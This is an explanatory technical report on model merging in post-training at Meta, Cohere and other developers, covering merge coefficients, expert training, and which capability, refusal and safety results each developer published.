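Meta disclosed much more about merging in a small model for phones. In *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a 1-billion-parameter model whose base version is a merge of four specialists. All four started from the same checkpoint and trained on different kinds of data for 500 steps each, while the learning rate fell from 10⁻⁵ to zero. They found that merging worked only late in pretraining and only with small updates, which fits the need for the models to stay close together.

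The researchers then compared the merged model with every model that went into it, which Meta had not done for Llama 3's language models. Across ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, the specialists' average scores ranged from 54.13 to 56.42, and the merged model averaged 56.73. It beat every specialist on nine of the ten tests. Most of the improvement over the starting checkpoint, which averaged 53.57, came from the specialist training. The merged model averaged only 0.31 points more than the best specialist.

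The report's main results give slightly different scores for the base model, averaging 56.17 on the same ten tests. This is lower than the averages of two of the specialists. The two sets of scores may come from different versions or separate test runs, and the gap between them is larger than the merge's advantage over the best specialist.

Huber and colleagues specify unequal coefficients but don't publish their values. Their formula also divides by the number of specialists, even though the coefficients already sum to 1. Taken literally, this would shrink every model weight to a quarter of its proper size, so it is probably a notation error.

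Meta trained MobileLLM-Pro for safety after the merge, in the last stage of instruction tuning, and accepted lower benchmark scores as a result. The main results for the finished assistant cover nine capability benchmarks and comparisons of its answers on four everyday tasks. They include no refusal or safety scores, although Meta may have measured them.

Researchers at Meta have also published an experiment that resembles Llama 3's post-training averaging. In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) trained five models with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 architecture on variations of one data mix. The five scored between 24.87% and 27.44% on a test of long documents, and a model made by averaging all five equally matched the best of them. Choosing which models to average and tuning their coefficients raised the score to 28.0%, but the researchers made those choices using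 scores from the same benchmark.

Averages of less similar models did worse. Maiti and colleagues averaged four 70-billion-parameter models that other developers had trained to use software tools. The best of the four scored 78.56%, while an equal average of them scored 68.33%. If Meta's variants of Llama 3 differed only slightly, the first experiment is more relevant, and the averages were probably about as good as their best inputs. Both experiments measured capability. The researchers recommend that developers disclose any averaging, describe it in detail, and test the resulting model for safety and bias. The Llama 3 report discloses the averages but describes them only briefly.

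Meta has revealed less about Muse, the family that followed Llama, whose first model, Muse Spark, it introduced in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta attributed a large reduction in computation to changes in architecture, optimisation and data selection in its technical post. *Life After Llama*, a news analysis of the launch, lists the training data and methods among the details that Meta did not disclose. Meta therefore did not say publicly at launch whether it had averaged weights.

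Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable for the model as deployed in the Meta AI assistant. For the updated Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) reports that risk reached the "high" threshold in some areas before safeguards and was lower with them in place. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as distilled from Muse, meaning that Meta trained it to imitate a larger model's outputs. Distillation doesn't combine the two models' weights, and it doesn't show whether the larger model was itself an average.

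## How did Cohere build Command A from six experts?

Cohere built Command A, released in 2025, by alternating between training a single model and training six experts side by side. Cohere describes this as the first large-scale attempt to combine several parallel lines of experts.

### The stages in order

1. Starting from the base model, Cohere trained an "Instruct" model on general requests, formatting, technical tasks and obedience to a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to a whole conversation).
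2. From the Instruct model, it trained six SFT experts, for code, safety, retrieval, maths, many languages, and general work with long documents. Retrieval here means answering from documents that the model looks up, and it goes together with using other software tools.
3. It merged the six into an "SFT soup".
4. From that soup, it trained six new experts in the same areas, using preference pairs or scored answers.
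5. It merged these into an "RL soup".
6. It polished the RL soup with more fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The result is Command A.

Cohere's overview describes the Instruct model's training as supervised learning, but its detailed account also includes preference training. The developers compared four preference-training methods and kept a checkpoint from the one that performed best. All six SFT experts therefore started from a model that had already been trained to favor some answers over others.

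The experts' own training differed considerably:

| Expert | Training before the SFT soup | Training after it | Merges inside the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | SFT on a broad mix, then on the best data | Offline learning from unit-test scores and preference pairs | Several seeds, then a merge with the parent model |
| Safety | SFT | Preference training for helpfulness, with SFT for safety | No mention |
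| Retrieval | SFT on tool-use data | Offline preference training | No mention |
| Maths | SFT, mostly on synthetic problems | Preference training on human ratings or on right and wrong solutions | Merges with instruction-tuned models |
| Multilingual | SFT in 23 languages | DPO with some SFT | Several seeds, for SFT only |
| General long-context | SFT on questions about long documents | No description | No mention |

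It's unclear where the long-context expert fits in this sequence. Cohere writes that it trained for long contexts in one stage of SFT "on top of the pretrained model", but also that all the experts started from the Instruct model. Cohere doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the long-context training may have come first and contributed to the Instruct model, which Cohere wanted to be good with long documents.

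### Why train separate experts?

Cohere trained separate experts mainly for organisational reasons. In a shared training run, every team has to agree on one data mix and one set of hyperparameters. A change that helps the code team can hurt the safety team, and nobody finds out until the run is over. With separate experts, each team could choose its own data, settings and training method and work at its own pace.

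The amount of data available also differs between areas. Developers can run programs against tests and compare maths answers with known solutions, so they can produce verified examples in bulk. Safety and retrieval depend more on people to write and label examples. Cohere judged that such unequal datasets would be hard to fit into one mix. It also says that 500 evaluation metrics informed the final model, and thinks this would have been much less practical with a more centralised organisation.

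Merging also let the developers rebalance the model late in the process. If the merged model was weak at maths, they could raise the maths expert's coefficient and get a new candidate without any more training. With joint training, they would have had to change the data mix and train again.

The teams were not fully independent, though. Cohere reports that much of the work of merging went into changing how the experts were trained, so the teams were asked to train different experts based on the results of a merge.

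### "RL experts" and offline preference training

In its overview, Cohere calls the experts trained after the SFT soup "RL experts". In the section on merging, it describes experts trained with offline preference optimisation and calls their merge the "off-pref soup". These are very likely the same six models, because both accounts place them between the SFT soup and polishing.

The two labels overlap because of a training method called Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), which Cohere used for the code, maths and retrieval experts. For a prompt with two answers, y₁ and y₂, it minimises

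$$\left[\,R(y_1)-R(y_2)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)\right]^2.$$

R is the score of an answer, π is the probability that the model gives it, and π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference model. The loss is zero when training has raised the log-probability of the better answer, relative to the worse one, by the difference in their scores divided by β. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from the reference.

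This counts as reinforcement learning because the model learns from scores. For the code expert, the score was the share of unit tests a program passed, or −1 if the answer contained no valid code. The formula can also be used with answers from a stored dataset instead of from the model in training, which makes the training offline. The multilingual expert used DPO and the safety expert used IPO, a closely related method. Both methods learn from stored pairs.

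The term "offline" therefore fits all of these experts whose method Cohere describes. Cohere clearly reports using online reinforcement learning, in which a model writes new answers during training and learns from their scores, only in polishing, after the last merge.

### Merges inside the experts

The number six undercounts the models that went into Command A, because some of the experts were themselves merges.

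The code team started with a large round of SFT, repeated it with different random seeds, and averaged the best two or three of the resulting models. It then trained the averaged model on its highest-quality data, again with several seeds, and merged the results. Cohere found that an averaged model was always a better starting point for more training than a single model.

Since a linear merge of linear merges is one linear merge, we can work out how much each of these seeds contributes to the soup. Suppose the code expert is an equal average of seeds A and B and has a coefficient of 0.3. Then

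$$0.3\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_A+\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_B\right)=0.15\,\theta_A+0.15\,\theta_B,$$

so each seed has a coefficient of 0.15, and the soup is an average of at least seven models. With three seeds, each would have 0.10. This only works back to the most recent training. The seeds from the code team's first round have no coefficient in the soup, because the team trained their average further before merging it with the other experts.

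After the SFT soup, the code team prepared a new starting point for CoPG by repeating the high-quality SFT and the seed merge on a model that was not a code expert, such as a merge of several experts. CoPG was more stable from this starting point than from an individual code model. To stabilize it further, the team mixed in steps of ordinary supervised training, and at the end it merged the trained model with the checkpoint from which CoPG had started.

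Merging with the parent shrinks the effect of the CoPG training. If the developers average the two models equally and then give the resulting expert a coefficient of 0.3, only 15% of the change from CoPG reaches the soup, rather than 30%. Cohere doesn't publish the proportions it used.

The multilingual team also averaged models trained with different random seeds. This helped slightly after SFT but not after preference training, so the team used it only for SFT.

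The maths team found that its best maths models sometimes made the combined model worse, so a maths model's own test scores were not a good enough guide. The team got better results by first merging various maths models with instruction-tuned ones and using the scores of these smaller merges to choose candidates for the full merge.

### Searching for the coefficients by hand

Cohere chose the coefficients by manual search. It looked for areas where the current merge was underperforming and raised the share of the matching experts. It also took the current best coefficients, shifted each expert's share a little, and tested the results.

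The first method works because giving an expert a larger share usually improves the merged model in that expert's area. But it can also reduce other experts' shares unintentionally. Suppose the code expert has a coefficient of 0.20 and the safety expert 0.15. If the developers raise code to 0.30 and shrink all the others in proportion, safety falls to 0.13, even though nobody decided to reduce it. Cohere reports that the losses in areas whose share falls are much less predictable than the gains.

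An exhaustive search would be impractical. With six experts, there are 3,003 possible sets of coefficients in steps of 0.1 and 53,130 in steps of 0.05. Making each merge takes little compute, but testing it means running a 111-billion-parameter model on thousands of questions. Shifting each of the six coefficients up and down once gives only 12 new candidates, so it makes sense to search around a set that already works. Cohere says evaluation is the bottleneck when merging models for a real product.

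An automatic search for merging coefficients was already available. In *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*, Khalifa, Tan and colleagues (2024) had merged 16 checkpoints of a 104-billion-parameter model, half from SFT and half from preference training. They called manual tuning tedious, unreliable and costly. Their algorithm tried a set of coefficients, measured the merged model's average score on the chosen tasks, and then favoured coefficients close to those that had scored well. After 50 rounds, it found merges that beat simple averages by up to 2.2 points on coding and instruction following, two tasks on which checkpoints that did better at one tended to do worse at the other.

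Several of the same researchers worked on Command A, so Cohere knew about this work when it chose to search manually. Cohere argues that such research assumes a fixed set of models and one or a few metrics, whereas its experts kept changing and it had to track many abilities at once. An algorithm also needs a single number to maximise. Khalifa and colleagues used the unweighted average of the task scores, but for Command A someone would first have had to decide how many points in maths are worth one point in safety. A manual search still requires that judgement, but developers can make it case by case, and outsiders have no formula to inspect.

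### Why Cohere kept to plain averaging

The more elaborate methods Cohere tried brought no significant gain and made the process more complicated. With SLERP, for example, the order of merging matters. Merging code with maths and then adding safety can give a different model from merging maths with safety and then adding code. Six experts can be merged one after another in 720 orders, each producing a separate candidate to test. A linear merge with given coefficients produces the same model in any order.

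Khalifa and colleagues had used only linear merging for similar reasons. It is simple, it needs neither training gradients nor a shared base model, and earlier research suggested that merging methods perform about equally well on very large models.

Later work with Command A qualifies this. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict which merging method would work best for a given pair of models. The network used measures of the models' similarity, such as the distance between their weights and how much their predictions differ on a few sample prompts. Among 240 training pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, linear merging was best for 96, SLERP for 88 and TIES for 56.

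They then made 100 three-way merges of 111-billion-parameter models and compared each with the relevant expert. On average, scores fell by 14.5% with linear merging, 13.9% with TIES and 12.4% with SLERP. When the network selected the methods and the order, they fell by 7.8%. Replacing linear merging with another fixed method gained about two points at most, roughly in line with Cohere's experience, while letting the network select for each merge gained almost seven.

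Some of that gain may come from the coefficients. Bolton and colleagues combined the models two at a time, with equal shares at each step. In a linear merge of three models, this gives the last model added a coefficient of ½ and the other two ¼ each, so changing the order changes the coefficients. A developer can make the same correction directly by tuning the coefficients by hand. The experiment had no hand-tuned merge for comparison, and Cohere reports an average loss of only 1.8% from its own merging, on different tests. It is therefore unclear whether the network would have improved Command A.

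### Finding experts that harmed each other

Including one expert sometimes lowered the merged model's scores in another expert's area, which Cohere calls a collision. To find collisions, the developers made "leave-one-out" merges of all the experts except one.

Suppose the six experts have equal shares and the merged model scores 70 on code. Leaving out any one of the other five raises the code expert's share from 1/6 to 1/5, so the code score should rise a little. If it rises to 71 when the safety, retrieval, multilingual or long-context expert is left out, but to 75 when the maths expert is left out, the maths expert is probably interfering with the code expert, because the larger share would explain only about one point of the gain.

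The test shows which expert is responsible but not why. One cause Cohere identified was small inconsistencies of style or formatting in the data the experts shared. If two teams format the same kind of answer differently, training moves the same weights in different directions in their experts, and the averaged model may not produce either format well.

The developers responded by adding a small amount of data from other areas to each expert's training. A rough model shows why this should help. Say that each expert's change from the shared starting model is a part c that all the experts learn, plus a part dᵢ of its own. The coefficients sum to 1, so the merge gives

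$$\theta_0+\sum_i \alpha_i\,(c+d_i)=\theta_0+c+\sum_i \alpha_i\,d_i.$$

Merging keeps in full what all the experts learn in common and scales down each specialist change by its coefficient. Shared and specialist changes don't separate this cleanly in real training, but the equation explains why Cohere would care more about consistency among the experts than about the best possible score for each one.

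The shared starting model helped for the same reason, and it also solved a problem with special tokens, which are markers with a fixed function, such as signalling a tool call. A model stores an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token. An expert that sees no tool calls in training doesn't learn useful embeddings for those markers, so averaging mixes trained values with untrained ones. The developers improved the result by taking these embeddings only from the experts that had trained them. Teaching the markers to the Instruct model first, so that every expert started with usable values, worked much better, even though those values were probably worse than a specialist's.

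The common start also made it easier to preserve the handling of long documents, which post-training tended to damage.

Khalifa and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's own score is a poor predictor of how much it helps a merge. Their best merges gave some weight to almost all 16 checkpoints, including ones that did badly on the tasks in question.

### The safety expert

The safety expert had to learn to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that resemble them. Cohere focused on five areas: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. By default, the model should give factual information on these subjects but produce nothing that encourages or enables harm.

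The team divided its data into requests that the model should refuse and requests that it should answer. The second group included factual questions about dangerous subjects and harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. Keeping the groups separate let the team use different methods for each.

SFT made the model safer than preference training did, but preference training was better at limiting over-refusal. So after the SFT soup, the team trained the safety expert with both at once, weighted equally. The preference pairs rewarded helpful answers, while the supervised examples reinforced safe ones. The team chose IPO for the preference training, though DPO did about as well. SLiC gave a worse balance between refusing too much and too little.

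The merge coefficients then determined how much of this training reached the combined model. Writing Δᵢ for each expert's change from the Instruct model, and Γᵢ for each later expert's change from the SFT soup, the weights before polishing are

$$\theta_{\text{RL soup}}=\theta_{\text{Instruct}}+\sum_i \alpha_i\,\Delta_i+\sum_i \beta_i\,\Gamma_i,$$

where the α and β are the coefficients of the two merges. If the safety expert had a coefficient of 0.15 in both, the merged weights would contain 15% of the change from its SFT and 15% of the change from its later training. The developers could double the safety data and cancel much of the effect by halving the coefficient.

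Keeping 15% of the weight change, however, might preserve most of the refusals or very few. The size of the change also matters. The safety expert's SFT had a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁴, twice the code expert's and four times the maths and multilingual experts'. Over the same number of steps, a higher rate would usually move the weights further, so equal coefficients would not have given the experts equal influence. Cohere doesn't give the number of steps.

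The merged model's safety training came from more than the safety expert. The multilingual expert's data included safety examples in many languages, and the small amounts of shared data used to train the other experts may have included some too. Even if we knew the safety expert's coefficient, we couldn't tell from it alone how much safety training the merged model retained.

### Polishing

Cohere says it trained the model again after the last merge to repair any faults that merging had introduced and to improve tone and style, which affect every kind of answer and belong to no single expert.

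Polishing began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each prompt, the developers generated four answers, ranked them with a reward model and trained the model on the best one. They had trained the reward model on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 higher-quality ones.

Next came offline preference training, with the highest-scoring answer to a prompt as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The developers dropped prompts whose answers scored poorly on average. They also added pairs that they could check in other ways:

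- For instructions, the preferred answer followed all of them and the rejected one did not.
- For maths, the preferred answer was correct and the rejected one was wrong.
- For code, the preferred program passed every unit test and the rejected one failed.

Cohere removed answer pairs in which the reward model scored the supposedly better answer lower. It trained with SRPO, the method it had chosen for the Instruct model. SRPO trains a model to both write and revise answers, and aims for first answers that revision can't improve.

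The last step was online reinforcement learning. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and CoPG adjusted the weights. Cohere limited other changes to the model by penalizing it for moving far from the reference model and by including some supervised training on good data.

The developers then alternated between offline preference training and online reinforcement learning until human ratings of the answers stopped improving. They found that alternating prevented regressions and made it harder for the model to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, since one method tended to correct problems the other had caused.

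Cohere writes that polishing also improved the model's ability to respond both safely and helpfully, more than any other stage did. Cohere describes the polishing data as covering instruction following, maths, code and several languages, but doesn't mention a dedicated safety set. Safety examples may have been among the "highest quality datasets" used for SFT, or the reward model may have scored safe answers higher. Either way, the safety expert and its merging coefficients don't fully determine Command A's final refusal behaviour.

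### What Cohere has not published

Cohere doesn't report the final coefficients of the two main merges, which are the most important missing numbers. It also doesn't say how many candidates it tested, how it weighted the 500 metrics, which experts conflicted when merged, or how much data each expert trained on. Cohere released the weights of the finished Command A, but in the report it doesn't announce a release of the Instruct model, the experts or the soups. Without those models, outsiders can't repeat the leave-one-out merges or measure the effect of a different safety coefficient.

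Cohere has published less about its later practice. In May 2026, it released Command A+, a mixture-of-experts model with 218 billion parameters, whose "experts" are sub-networks inside one model. In its documentation, Cohere describes the post-training in one sentence, which mentions supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not merging. The same sentence would be true of Command A, which was merged, so it doesn't show whether Cohere still merges separately trained models.

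## What did Cohere test after merging Command A?

Cohere published results for Command A at several stages of its development. The merged model's scores mostly measure capability, and the safety scores are for the finished model. The table shows which version each result is for.

| Version | Published results | Safety scores in the text or tables |
|---|---|---|
| Safety expert | None | None |
| Code expert | Programming benchmarks | None |
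| Merged model | Changes from the experts' scores, human comparisons with GPT-4o | None |
| Merged model after brief fine-tuning | A description of the gains, without scores | None |
| Polished model (Command A) | Main benchmarks, human comparisons | Unsafe answers, over-refusal, safety modes, bias |

### How much did merging lose?

Cohere compared the merged model's score on each metric with the best expert's score. The merged model scored 1.8% lower on average. On the overwhelming majority of metrics, it stayed within 2.5% of the best expert, and on some it scored higher. Merging preserved retrieval and general performance best and code performance least.

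Cohere doesn't say how many metrics these figures cover. It also doesn't say whether they describe the first merge (the SFT soup) or the second (the RL soup), so they may not describe the model that went into polishing.

The comparison may slightly exaggerate the loss, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high.

A small average drop can still hide large losses on some metrics. If 480 of 500 metrics fell by 1% and the other 20 fell by 21%, the average drop would be 1.8%, and 96% of the metrics would be within 2.5% of the expert. The 20 could include every safety metric. Gains on some metrics would also offset losses on others in the average.

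Even a small drop in a safety score can matter when failures are rare. If an expert answers 90% of dangerous requests safely and the merged model's score is 2.5% lower, at 87.75%, unsafe answers rise from 10 to 12.25 per hundred, an increase of more than a fifth.

Two models with similar scores can also fail on different questions. An expert that gets 80 of 100 questions right and a merged model that gets 79 right might share only 65 correct answers. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) measures this overlap as the share of an expert's correct answers that the merged model also gets right. Cohere gives no such figure for Command A.

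Cohere reports that merging was very stable at this size. Large changes to the experts' coefficients changed performance in a domain by only 2 to 3%, and "very few candidates" failed catastrophically at any capability. This suggests that the result didn't depend on finding exactly the right coefficients. But Cohere doesn't give the number of candidates or its threshold for a catastrophic failure, so readers can't tell how common these failures were. It also doesn't name the capabilities that failed. And a developer can discard a bad candidate only if a test reveals the problem.

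### Cheap merges, expensive tests

Evaluation was the bottleneck for Cohere because it takes far more arithmetic than merging, as a rough count shows. A weighted average of six models takes about 11 operations per weight, or 1.2 trillion for 111 billion weights. Generating text takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so the whole merge needs about as much arithmetic as generating five or six tokens. A test with 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would need nearly a million times as much arithmetic as the merge.

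Cohere used human annotators only for its most promising candidates, because a full comparison of two models took about 65 people. To test safety, it relied mainly on automated judges because they were faster and cheaper.

Cohere describes the 500 metrics that informed the final model as a guide to decisions during development, which doesn't imply that it ran all 500 on every candidate or repeated them all after polishing. Its overview of published evaluations names 37 benchmarks and some internal datasets. This is compatible with the figure of 500 because one benchmark can supply many metrics, for instance one per language. For safety, the overview names only one public benchmark, XSTest, alongside internal datasets. The share of the 500 metrics that measured safety is unknown.

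### What polishing changed

After merging the expert models into Command A, Cohere trained the merged model for a small number of supervised steps, at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than in the main fine-tuning. This brought many metrics up to or above the experts' level. Cohere's explanation is that merging combines the experts' abilities but leaves their internal representations slightly misaligned, and that brief training corrects this.

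Full polishing was much more extensive. To measure its effect, Cohere had annotators compare answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o with those from two versions of Command A: a checkpoint from the expert merging, before polishing, and the final model. Annotators didn't know which model had written which answer. A tie counted as half a win, so a 50% win rate means annotators preferred the two models equally.

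| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Win rate before polishing | Win rate after polishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 350 | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning | 150 | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code | 300 | 30.0% | 46.8% |

The overall win rate, weighted by the number of prompts, rose from 37.9% to 49.2%. If we treat the two comparisons as independent samples, the standard error of that 11-point gain is at most 2.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The separate gains are less certain. For reasoning, the gain was 10 points and the standard error could be almost 6.

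The merged model therefore differed from the released one in ways that people noticed. Neither its win rates nor its 1.8% drop from the experts' scores describes Command A. For the same reason, Cohere would have needed to repeat any safety test of the merged model after polishing.

Code performance fell the most in the merge and improved the most in polishing, so polishing may have repaired the damage. But Cohere gives no human win rate for the code expert, so the merged model's 30% win rate may have had a cause other than the merge. The human test also differed from most code benchmarks in that its prompts focused more on analysing and debugging programs than on writing them.

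Polishing trained the model to give answers that people prefer, so we would expect a large gain on a test of human preference. Such a gain is weaker evidence about accuracy or safety. Cohere also compared the RL soup with the polished model on many other metrics and found that some domains improved substantially, with human preference improving most.

Each phase of polishing could correct problems from the previous one, so a test result from partway through could be out of date after the next phase.

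### From code expert to finished model

The code expert is the only expert whose benchmark scores Cohere lists beside Command A's. Command A's scores reflect both merging and polishing, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

| Benchmark | Code expert | Command A |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, six programming languages | 77.5 | 76.2 |
| HumanEval, JavaScript only | 79.9 | 64.6 |
| HumanEval, Java only | 76.2 | 86.0 |
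| Translating COBOL into Python | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Spider (database queries), test set | 85.4 | 80.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 23.4 | 26.8 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 8.9 | 14.7 |

The average in the first row barely changed, even though JavaScript fell by more than 15 points and Java rose by almost 10. The average hides the large JavaScript loss, but the underlying scores are public.

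On LBPP, another set of programming problems, Command A scored 58.2 in JavaScript and the expert scored 54.3, so the HumanEval result doesn't show that the finished model lost its ability in the language. A change in how the model formatted its HumanEval answers could explain the difference, although Cohere doesn't discuss it.

Command A's six HumanEval language scores average 77.1, but the reported average is 76.2, so at least one number is probably wrong. If a single language score is too high, correcting it would either leave the fall in JavaScript unchanged or make it larger.

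### Safety tests of the finished model

Cohere calls the polished model Command A and labels the code expert separately. The safety scores for "Command A" are therefore very probably from the polished model, although Cohere doesn't specify a checkpoint in the safety section. They don't apply to Cohere's later model, Command A+.

The main test used prompts designed to draw out harmful content, with no system prompt. A language model judged each answer, and Cohere reports an absolute safety score of 70.4%. The rates of safe answers varied widely by subject:

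| Subject | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 89.7% |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 87.5% |
| Misinformation | 67.9% |
| Sexual content | 63.1% |
| Self-harm | 61.2% |

The overall score is supposed to be the plain average of these five rates, which is 73.9%, but the published score is lower. The table's averages are correct for all five smaller models and too low for all nine large ones. Including each large model's relative safety score as a sixth value would bring the averages to within about a point of the published totals, so someone may have included that column by mistake. Command A ranks third among the large models either way, but it trails the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 9.6 points in the published totals and 16.8 in the recalculated ones.

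For the relative safety score, a jury of language models compares two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the safer one, or the better one if both are equally safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won only 26.4% of its comparisons with Command A, even though it answered safely more often. Cohere attributes this to Command A giving fuller answers, while many other models gave unspecific refusals. The jury agreed with human annotators 77.7% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

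Command A refused few harmless requests, with an over-refusal rate of 1.1% on XSTest, a public set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, and 7.1% on an internal set. Cohere regards XSTest as too easy to separate current models, which makes the internal result more informative. On the internal set, Command A tied with GPT-4o for the highest rate among the large models. The internal prompts came from attempts to find faults in an earlier Cohere model, so they may be especially hard for Cohere's models. The published percentages are consistent with an internal set of about 170 prompts, of which Command A would have refused 12 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7.

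Cohere also tested two safety modes that a business can select through the system prompt. Contextual mode is the looser one, and strict mode avoids sensitive subjects altogether. For each mode, the accuracy is the mean of two rates: how often the model answers requests it should answer, and how often it refuses those it should refuse. Cohere publishes the accuracy and the over-refusal rate, from which we can work out the rate of correct refusals:

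| Mode | Accuracy | Over-refusal | Correct refusals (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 75.4% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Strict | 87.5% | 10.2% | 85% |

Accuracy alone would not show how the modes' errors differ. A model that wrongly refused 40% of acceptable requests and correctly refused 91% of unacceptable ones would behave very differently from Command A in contextual mode but have almost the same accuracy.

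The 70.4% score comes from tests without a system prompt, but the downloadable model runs in contextual mode by default, according to documentation from Cohere Labs, the company's research arm. The score may therefore not match what people see with the standard settings, even though the weights are the same. The documentation doesn't mention merging and gives no safety scores.

Cohere also tested the model in other languages and for bias. In nine languages, it measured over-refusal and safe answers to prompts about misinformation, violence and hate. In five of the nine, no compared model did better than Command A on one measure without doing worse on the other. To test for bias, Cohere had the model summarise job applicants' CVs after researchers changed details that indicated race or gender. The summaries differed meaningfully in about 1% of the tests for race and in none for gender.

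### Did polishing do the most for safety?

Cohere claims that polishing most improved the model's ability to respond "safely and helpfully". This is plausible because polishing trained the whole model directly, while merging kept only a fraction of the safety expert's changes. Cohere could also compare versions of the model that nobody outside the company has seen.

Still, Cohere gives no numbers for the claim. It highlights retrieval, general performance and code when discussing the metrics before and after merging, and human preference when discussing polishing. Neither discussion includes a safety score. The safety appendix gives the safety expert's training settings and more results for finished models, but no scores for the expert or the merged model. Cohere may well have measured safety at those stages, since the claim implies some comparison between stages.

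The wording also combines two qualities that can change separately. Suppose a model and its rival both answer 100 prompts safely, and the jury prefers the model's answer on 45 of them before polishing and 60 after. The model's relative safety score rises by 15 points, even though it never gave an unsafe answer. Fewer needless refusals would likewise make the model more helpful without making it refuse more dangerous requests. If Cohere based its claim on measures like these, polishing may have improved the quality of safe answers more than it reduced the number of unsafe ones.

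A stronger test would run the same prompts on the safety expert, the RL soup and the polished Command A model, and report unsafe answers and over-refusals separately for each. Comparing the expert with the soup would show how the second merge changed the model's behaviour, and comparing the soup with Command A would show the effect of polishing.

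## Which other developers merge post-training variants, and what do they test?

At least four other developers have released or deployed models that they merged during post-training. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) announces an open model with 3 billion parameters. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes a mixture-of-experts reasoning model with 560 billion parameters. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online shopping company Shopee, describes another very large reasoning model, CompassMax-V3-Thinking. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes T-pro-2.1, which handles half of the traffic on the Russian company T-Tech's internal AI platform, about 116 million requests a month.

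Of the four developers, only Meituan has a separate category for safety tests, and its scores are for a model that it trained further after the merge.

| Model | Inputs | Reason for merging | Method and coefficients | Training after the merge | Tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Preference-trained checkpoints and one earlier checkpoint | Recover the handling of long inputs | Average, then a linear merge at 0.9 and 0.1 | None | Capability |
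| CompassMax-V3-Thinking | A reasoning model and an e-commerce model | Add reasoning at low cost | TIES, no coefficients given | Reinforcement learning in two phases | E-commerce, languages, general ability, reasoning and code |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | Science and maths, coding and agentic experts | Avoid interference in joint training | Three-step fusion, no coefficients given | General reinforcement learning | Capability and safety |
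| T-pro-2.1 | Instruction, function-calling and general experts | Avoid interference in joint training | SLERP in two stages, 0.8 in the second | None | Capability |

### Merging to restore or add an ability

Hugging Face merged SmolLM3 to repair its handling of long inputs, as Cohere did with some of its experts. The developers had trained the model on long inputs, then on about 140 billion tokens of worked reasoning, then with SFT, and finally with anchored preference optimisation (APO), a variant of DPO. Scores rose in maths, science, code, chat and several languages, but fell on RULER, a test of long inputs. The developers traced the loss to the reasoning stage. The preference examples, limited to 24,000 tokens, may have added to it.

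They averaged the checkpoints from preference training into a soup. They then merged the soup with a checkpoint from mid-training (here, the long-input and reasoning stages) that still handled long inputs well:

$$\theta_{\text{SmolLM3}} = 0.9\,\theta_{\text{soup}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{mid}} = \theta_{\text{mid}} + 0.9\,(\theta_{\text{soup}}-\theta_{\text{mid}}).$$

The announcement doesn't identify the mid-training checkpoint. Because the reasoning stage caused the damage, the checkpoint probably dates from before that stage or early in it. If so, the merge reversed a tenth of every later change to the weights, whether from reasoning training, SFT or preference training.

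Reversing a tenth of the changes restored the RULER score to the base model's level on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, so a merge coefficient is a poor guide to how much of a behaviour survives.

Hugging Face released the merged model without further training, and its published scores are for that version. The model solved 36.7% of the problems in AIME 2025, a maths competition, with extended reasoning on and 9.3% with it off. The announcement includes only capability benchmarks and no refusal or safety results, though Hugging Face may have tested safety without reporting it. It also includes no scores for the soup to compare with the merged model's.

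Shopee merged models to give CompassMax-V3, which was good at e-commerce tasks, the ability to reason at length before answering. Training an e-commerce model to do this directly would have cost too much, and there was no existing e-commerce reasoning model to learn from. Shopee therefore fine-tuned a general model on long reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 and merged it with CompassMax-V3.

Shopee's developers tried task vectors, a method called DARE that discards part of each model's changes, and TIES, which they found the most consistent. TIES drops each model's smallest changes, picks a direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. With two models, when their changes to a weight go in opposite directions, TIES keeps only the larger one. If the coefficients scale the changes before this step, raising one model's coefficient also affects which changes are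 kept. That might explain why Shopee found that the reasoning model's share affected the result significantly. The section on merging doesn't give a value for that share.

After the merge, the model went through two phases of reinforcement learning. The first covered code, maths and instruction following, and the second added e-commerce, tool use and general questions. On 17 in-house e-commerce tasks, the finished model averaged 85.79 and CompassMax-V3 averaged 85.14. The finished model did better on ten tasks, worse on six and the same on one. Two thirds of the total gain came from a single task, inferring how product tags relate. The e-commerce skills therefore survived, but the scores don't separate what the merge preserved from what the later training rebuilt.

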